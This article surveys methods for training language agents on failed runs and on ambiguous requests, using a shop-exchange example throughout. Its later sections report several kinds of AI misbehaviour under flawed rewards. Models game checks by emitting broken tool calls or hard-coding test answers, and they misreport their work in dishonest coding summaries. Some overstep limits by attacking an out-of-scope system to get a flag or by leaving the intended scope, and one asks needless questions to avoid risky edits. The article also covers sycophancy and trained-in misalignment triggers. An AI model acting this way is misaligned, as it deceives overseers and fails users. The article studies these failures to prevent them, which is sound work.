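When an agent misreads a request, a low score marks the run as bad but doesn't identify the right reading. The most direct remedy is to train the agent on the original request paired with a run that satisfies it. In the shop example, that would be "cancel my order and get me the blue one" followed by a swap.

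The KwaiKAT team produces corrected runs like this with temporary hints. In many failed runs, the agent found the right part of a program but overlooked a requirement or didn't read the decisive test. The team repeats such a task with a hint about what to inspect, without giving the solution. The hints raised the success rate to about 20% on tasks the agent had never solved. The team then keeps the successful program change but has the model write a new run that leads to it without the hint. It discards the new run if the change fails the tests or if any trace of the hint remains.

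Hindsight relabelling instead keeps the run and changes the request. If the agent cancelled the order and told the shopper to buy a blue bottle separately, the run becomes a correct response to "Cancel my order. I'll buy a blue one myself." The developer can then use the failed run as a successful example.

The new request has to match what the agent did. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a request only if the tool results support every fact in it and two judge models are each sufficiently confident that the run satisfies it. If no request passes, it rejects the run. This should exclude the run with the green bottle, because "change it to green" doesn't match a run in which the agent says a blue bottle is coming.

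*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) asks a language model which instruction a run was following. It uses the suggested instruction only if the run's estimated value is higher under that instruction than under the original. According to the paper, the language model can suggest inaccurate instructions, especially after a long run.

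Relabelling consistently increased the share of successful examples in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), from half to about two thirds. The system used those examples to write a knowledge base for the agent and didn't change the model's weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about training.

Relabelling also leaves the original mistake uncorrected. The relabelled run teaches the agent how to cancel an order when someone wants a cancellation, but not that this shopper wanted a swap. A developer who wants to fix the misreading still needs the corrected run.

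### A hint at the faulty turn

Cursor used a more local correction for Composer's next version. As Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains, a run can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one bad call barely affects the final reward. The company's method changes the model's behaviour at that call:

1. Choose the message where the model should have done something different.
2. Write a short hint and insert it into the conversation at that point.
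3. Calculate how likely the model is to produce each possible next token with the hint (the teacher) and without it (the student).
4. Update the model so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, for that turn only.

The teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the hint. The update minimises the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The model also continues to train on the final reward for the whole run.

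In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and gets the error "Tool not found". The hint lists the available tools, which makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. In the shop, the agent might give the cancellation a 70% probability and the swap 20%. With the hint "The shopper wants this bottle in blue", it might give the cancellation 5% and the swap 90%. Training would move the agent's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, without discouraging the agent from looking up the order.

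The hint has to contain something the agent could have worked out. If the shopper has ordered both a bottle and a backpack, the hint "The shopper means the bottle" would make the teacher choose correctly, but the student would learn to guess. A better hint is "Two items fit this request, so ask which one." The right hint therefore depends on whether the agent had the information it needed, and a wrong diagnosis would train the wrong behaviour.

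Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool calls. Cursor doesn't report how much the method helped, and it also changed other parts of the training at the same time, such as using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

### Rewarding a useful question

To avoid ambiguous requests in its software tasks, the KwaiKAT team rewrites each task description from the correct solution and its tests, then removes any that are still unclear. This prevents training from punishing a reasonable guess, but the model gets no practice in asking for clarification.

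Ordinary preference data can discourage clarifying questions. Annotators usually judge replies without seeing what happens next, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a question by the answers it leads to. Simulated users, each with a different reading of the request, answer the model's question. The model then replies to each user, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way. If the scores are equal, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions.

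In the shop, with shoppers equally likely to mean either item, the scores would be:

| | Only a bottle on order | A bottle and a backpack on order |
|---|---|---|
| Change an item at once | 100% | 50% |
| Ask "The bottle or the backpack?" | 100% | 100% |
| Preferred response | Change the item | Ask |

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on factual questions with three small models. When the models always asked a question first, training on later answers gave F1 scores of 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. A standard reward model trained on comparisons of single replies gave 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5.

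Learning when to ask was harder. A version that could either ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising questions that it could answer correctly without help. The scores may also overstate how useful the questions were, since asking helped even when a request had only one answer. The simulated users had access to the intended answer, and although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright, subtler clues could have remained.

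Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow:

reward = task success − cost of length + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit of 1, and a judge model rates interactivity. A question can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better result later, but an unnecessary question adds length, which is penalized.

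Wu and colleagues compared their training with prompting the same model to ask questions. The version that did best on maths raised accuracy there from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programming tests passed from 11.0% to 13.0%. Its interactivity rating for document editing rose from 62 to 92, but this is less surprising because training rewarded interactivity directly. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and people spent 10.4% less time. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* page gives the time saved as 129 seconds compared with the best alternative.

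A developer who knows what the request leaves out can use a more direct reward. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start with a full description of an image, hide some details and write a short request from the rest. A simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the assistant's final description, so recovering two of three gives a reward of 0.67.

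They define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. In the table above, asking is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when there are two items and 0 when there is one. Some of the simulated users lose patience and stop answering, so the assistant has to ask the most valuable questions first.

This approach also worked with real people. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, the trained assistant produced images that matched the target significantly better and asked significantly fewer questions. But every training request lacked at least one detail, so the assistant never trained on a request that needed no questions.

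Two other projects separate the skills involved. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives one reward for deciding correctly whether to ask and another for how well the question brings out the missing fact. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies 700 incomplete software tasks and bases its reward on how much a missing detail affects the result and whether the user is likely to know it. For example, the database's internal settings might affect the result a great deal, but a shopper couldn't answer a question about them.

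### When annotators disagree

Ambiguous requests also affect the preference data that developers use to train reward models. Two annotators may prefer different replies because they read the request differently, even if neither reply is worse. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One reply describes itself as a server, and the other prints the prompt a real server would display.

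The researchers examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples the researchers read by hand, an underspecified request contributed to 20% and 22% of the disagreements, which would be about 8% and 5% of all pairs. Differences in taste, such as over length and format, were more common.

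Standard reward models hide these disagreements. The usual model gives each reply a single score and predicts the probability that someone will prefer reply *A* to reply *B*:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose three of four annotators think the shopper means the bottle, and one thinks the backpack. If the developer trains on all four votes, the best prediction for this pair is 75%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. If the developer keeps only the majority choice, as is common, the target becomes 100%, and training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. The main model then learns to change the bottle confidently, although a quarter of the annotators read the request differently.

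Using every vote didn't solve the problem. With either method, the difference between two replies' scores was slightly worse than guessing at identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply. The best model ranked a disputed pair above another pair 62% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use such a model to find disputed examples and check whether the request was ambiguous, but would still miss many of them.

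Using a judge model as the reward can make the agent even less likely to ask. On underspecified requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings, but 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. Covering several readings works for a factual question but not for the shopper, because the agent can modify the order only once.

### Grading refusals against the policy

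A reward based only on task success treats every refusal as a failure. An agent trained this way would learn to get around the rule about processed orders whenever its tools allowed it. The grader should therefore first decide whether the policy allows the task:

| | The agent does the task | The agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows it | Grade the result | Penalise the refusal |
| The policy forbids it | Penalise the violation, even if the work is good | Reward the refusal and a correct explanation |

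τ-bench gives correct refusals full marks, but an agent that declines because it wrongly thinks it has no exchange tool would leave the order unchanged too, and get the same score. Checking the stated reason against the policy would separate the two.

General-purpose judge models are poor substitutes for this check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined cases where human annotators disagreed and one reply complied while the other refused. The judge preferred the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both replies were refusals, those that clearly said they couldn't comply lost 71% of the time to those that didn't. An agent trained on such a judge could learn to comply when a rule forbids it, or to hide that it is refusing.

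If a separate filter blocked the request, the model made no decision that training could improve. In Cursor's benchmark results for Composer 2, OpenAI's filters refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks, and Cursor scored them as zero. This is reasonable for comparing products, since the user gets no result whether the model fails or a filter blocks it. In training, a zero reward would discourage whatever the model had done before the filter intervened, so the developer should exclude the run and examine the filter.

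### Using failure attribution as a reward

Some researchers use automatic diagnosis to decide which steps of a training run to penalise. The method in *HPFA* (2026) finds the first error, gives credit to the steps before it and penalises those that follow. If the agent entered the green bottle's number, it would still get credit for understanding the request and proposing the swap.

The KwaiKAT team penalises some errors at the turn where they occur, such as a tool call with a missing argument. It also trains a second model, a critic, to estimate the remaining reward at each point in a run. During training, the critic receives the final test results and later steps, which the agent doesn't have. A step gets a positive advantage if things turn out better than the critic estimated, so different steps in one run can get different feedback.

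A judge model that looks for broader mistakes, such as not testing a repair, can learn from rewards too. The KwaiKAT team compares the judge's list of violations with a human's:

reward = share of real violations found − λ × number of false ones

where λ sets the penalty for a false accusation. If a run contains two real violations and the judge reports one of them plus one that didn't happen, it earns 0.5 − λ. The second term matters because a judge that listed every possible violation would otherwise earn full marks.

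*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses step rewards to diagnose failures. It calculates a reward for every step in the Who&When runs, then tests whether the lowest one marks the decisive error. On one of the two sets, this roughly matched AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors. The task remained hard for all the methods. Automatic diagnosis still misses the exact step in most long runs, so many penalties based on it would fall on the wrong action.

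Pu and colleagues argue against detailed rewards for this reason. They reward only complete success and have the model attempt each task 32 times, so that even hard tasks usually produce some successes to compare with the failures. When they gave partial credit for each test passed, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.5% to 77.7%. The KwaiKAT team does give partial credit, for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. Pu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small difference doesn't settle which approach is better, but their results show that an agent can learn long tasks without a diagnosis of every step.

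Finding the right step also isn't enough if the fault lies outside the model. When the exchange tool loses the update but reports success, the run goes wrong at that false message. A method that can only assign the fault to one of the agent's own actions would probably choose the correct tool call just before the message, or the reply that repeated the message to the shopper.

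## What happens when training blames the wrong cause?

If developers mistake a model's own error for an outside fault, training can teach the model to make that error more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two such cases at Cursor in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. If developers instead blame the model for a real outside fault, training can teach it to hide the fault.

### Broken tool calls

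Cursor trains Composer partly on its users' reactions. It releases a version of the model, turns what users do next into rewards, updates and tests the model, then releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call, as if the cause lay outside the model. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

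Discarding a run doesn't reward it, so the effect must be indirect. Suppose that on a hard task, the model makes a real attempt 90% of the time and emits a broken call 10% of the time. Most real attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. If their share falls to 80%, the share of broken calls rises to 20%, even though none was rewarded. On an easy task, most real attempts succeed, so training makes them more likely and broken calls rarer. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this process could produce them without the model planning to make them.

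Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. This also corrected the diagnosis, because a malformed call is normally an execution error.

The case suggests that developers can safely exclude a fault from training only if the model can't cause it. This rule is stricter than asking what caused the fault in one run. Slow servers may cause most timeouts, for instance, but a model can also cause one by running a slow command. If developers exclude all timeouts, the model may learn to run slow commands when it is about to fail.

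Developers need evidence that the model can't influence, such as the server's own logs, to tell slow servers from slow commands. Without such evidence, a small penalty like the one Pu and colleagues used for crashes may be the best compromise. Developers can also compare how often runs are excluded, per tool call, on easy and hard tasks. A real outage should affect both about equally, so a higher rate on hard tasks would suggest that the model is causing some of the faults.

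### Questions that avoid a risk

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking scores better even if the request is clear and the edit is difficult.

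Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

A developer who read only the questions might have concluded that users were writing ambiguous requests. The test of available information would show otherwise if the answers were already in the request or the code. Scoring questions by their results, as Zhang, Knox and Choi do, would remove the incentive.

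OpenAI also found similar behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its later system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on that model's tests and safeguards, lists it as "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI tests for.

### When "I don't know" scores zero

The opposite mistake is to score missing information as the model's failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examine tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

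*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine use all-or-nothing grading and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. The tenth can give partial credit, but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

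*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the agent in the shop when the shopper could equally well mean the bottle or the backpack:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 50% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | "I don't know" |

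(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The agent can do better than either of these by asking. Kalai and colleagues observe that all-or-nothing tests give no credit for asking for clarification, but their analysis leaves out requests whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt. Their penalty would discourage the agent from guessing about the backpack, but it wouldn't reward the agent for asking.

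Access to a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing or the tool is broken. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times while its search tool is down. It reports the problem in four runs and guesses in the other four, once correctly. The correct guess scores 1 and the other seven runs score 0. Using the group-relative advantage from the previous section, the correct guess gets +2.65 and each of the other runs gets −0.38. The four reports total −1.51 and the four guesses total +1.51, so training favours guessing even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

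Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score, but they don't train models under both grading rules to measure how much difference the rules make. Invented answers also have other causes. By their analysis, a model can produce them before anyone grades it, particularly about facts that appear only once in its training data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations. One is a proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every input. The other is training on human ratings, because people prefer answers that agree with them.

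### Broken tools and impossible tasks in system cards

Developers now test for this behaviour before they release a model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that normally require a search, with the search tool unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

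The test measures whether the model discloses the fault, which isn't quite the same as whether it invents an answer. A model could admit that it had no search tool and still make up a figure, or it could answer correctly from memory without mentioning the missing tool.

A related test looks for false claims in a model's final report on a coding task, such as saying it checked something when it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out an instruction against dishonesty that its products include, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Anthropic's models have improved on a similar measure. Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's blog post about Anthropic's system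 card.

OpenAI tested what models do when they can't complete a task honestly. It used some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, where a model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that part in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it failed without cheating in almost all of them.

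OpenAI's training had penalised cheating on other tasks but hadn't used this trap, so the result is some evidence that the effect of the training extends to new tasks. However, Astra's reasoning on these problems was often about whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

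Outsiders can't always judge such results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the Astra card doesn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

### When approval counts as success

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat real users than a simulated test, because people trying to get something done will notice. But users can't penalise a failure they haven't discovered. When the exchange tool wrongly reports success and the agent promises a blue bottle, the shopper may give the chat a thumbs-up and find out only a week later that the exchange failed.

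Users may also approve of an answer because it is pleasant. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

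OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that things went right, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These results were good, and the model did well on most of the automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the user data and release it, which it later called the wrong decision.

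The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used fresh data and the model's memory of past chats. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the ratings look good.

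What users do with the result may be better evidence than what they say about it. In Cursor's comparison of two versions of Composer, a measure of whether the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, but a more agreeable model might achieve that without writing better code.

### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

Sometimes developers know that a reward encourages the wrong behaviour but can't easily fix it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) leave the reward or training examples unchanged and change the prompt instead. They explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training, then leave that request out when people use the model.

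Suppose the training examples include programs that pass a test by hard-coding its expected answer. If the prompt asks for an ordinary program, the model learns to respond to ordinary requests by hard-coding. But if the prompt says that the code should work only on the given test, the same program is what the user asked for, and the model can learn to follow that instruction without learning to cheat when the prompt doesn't include it.

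Wichers and colleagues tested this on four sets of examples, each of which taught a useful skill along with a bad habit:

| Skill | Bad habit in the examples | Instruction added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | Hard-coding the test's answer | Pass only this test | Less cheating and more correct programs |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambiance | Score those reviews higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
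| Solving maths problems | Always agreeing with the user | Behave as if the user is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Writing persuasive replies | Insulting the other person | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five wordings |

Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much worse, so the effect isn't just due to using a different prompt in training. The more an instruction brought out the bad habit before training, the better it generally prevented the habit afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the instructions brought out any cheating.

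The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Developers also have to know about the bad habit in advance. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Early results also suggest the protection may weaken with longer training.

These experiments all trained models to imitate examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a similar instruction in a testbed for cheating in reinforcement learning. Two small models cheated in nearly 100% of cases with the instruction and almost never without it.

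But the habit can return in situations that resemble the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using a prompt that told it to lie. They then asked it unrelated questions to see whether it had become harmful more generally. When these questions came with the training prompt, 21.6% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned if another model had written the training lies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The model trained on GPT-4.1's own lies gave no such answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

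In another experiment, the training examples gave GPT-4.1 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt, they called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different training prompt produced far fewer accidental triggers.

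Training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning usually does, reduced the problem for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped but did not solve the problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests another remedy, which trains the model to respond when the prompt is restored as it would without the prompt.

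### Disobedience or compliance?

These experiments show that what a model learns from an episode depends on the instruction as well as the reward. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order to close the ticket faster, and a faulty grader rewards every closed ticket. If the agent was told to serve the shopper, the reward trains it to ignore what shoppers want. But if it was told that only closing the ticket matters in this exercise, it has followed its instructions, and the same reward is less likely to affect how it treats shoppers elsewhere.

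Like hindsight relabelling, this gives the agent no practice at swapping the bottle. If developers can identify the runs that exploited the grader, they can address the cause more directly by repairing the grader and penalising those runs.

Labelling honest runs as permitted cheating seems to do less harm. When Wichers and colleagues added their instructions to examples without the bad habit, they found no significant loss in task performance, although one of the two models they checked became worse at following instructions in general. Developers may therefore be able to use the method without diagnosing every episode correctly, but they need to test the finished model with prompts that resemble the permission, because an innocent instruction to close tickets quickly might bring the cancellations back.
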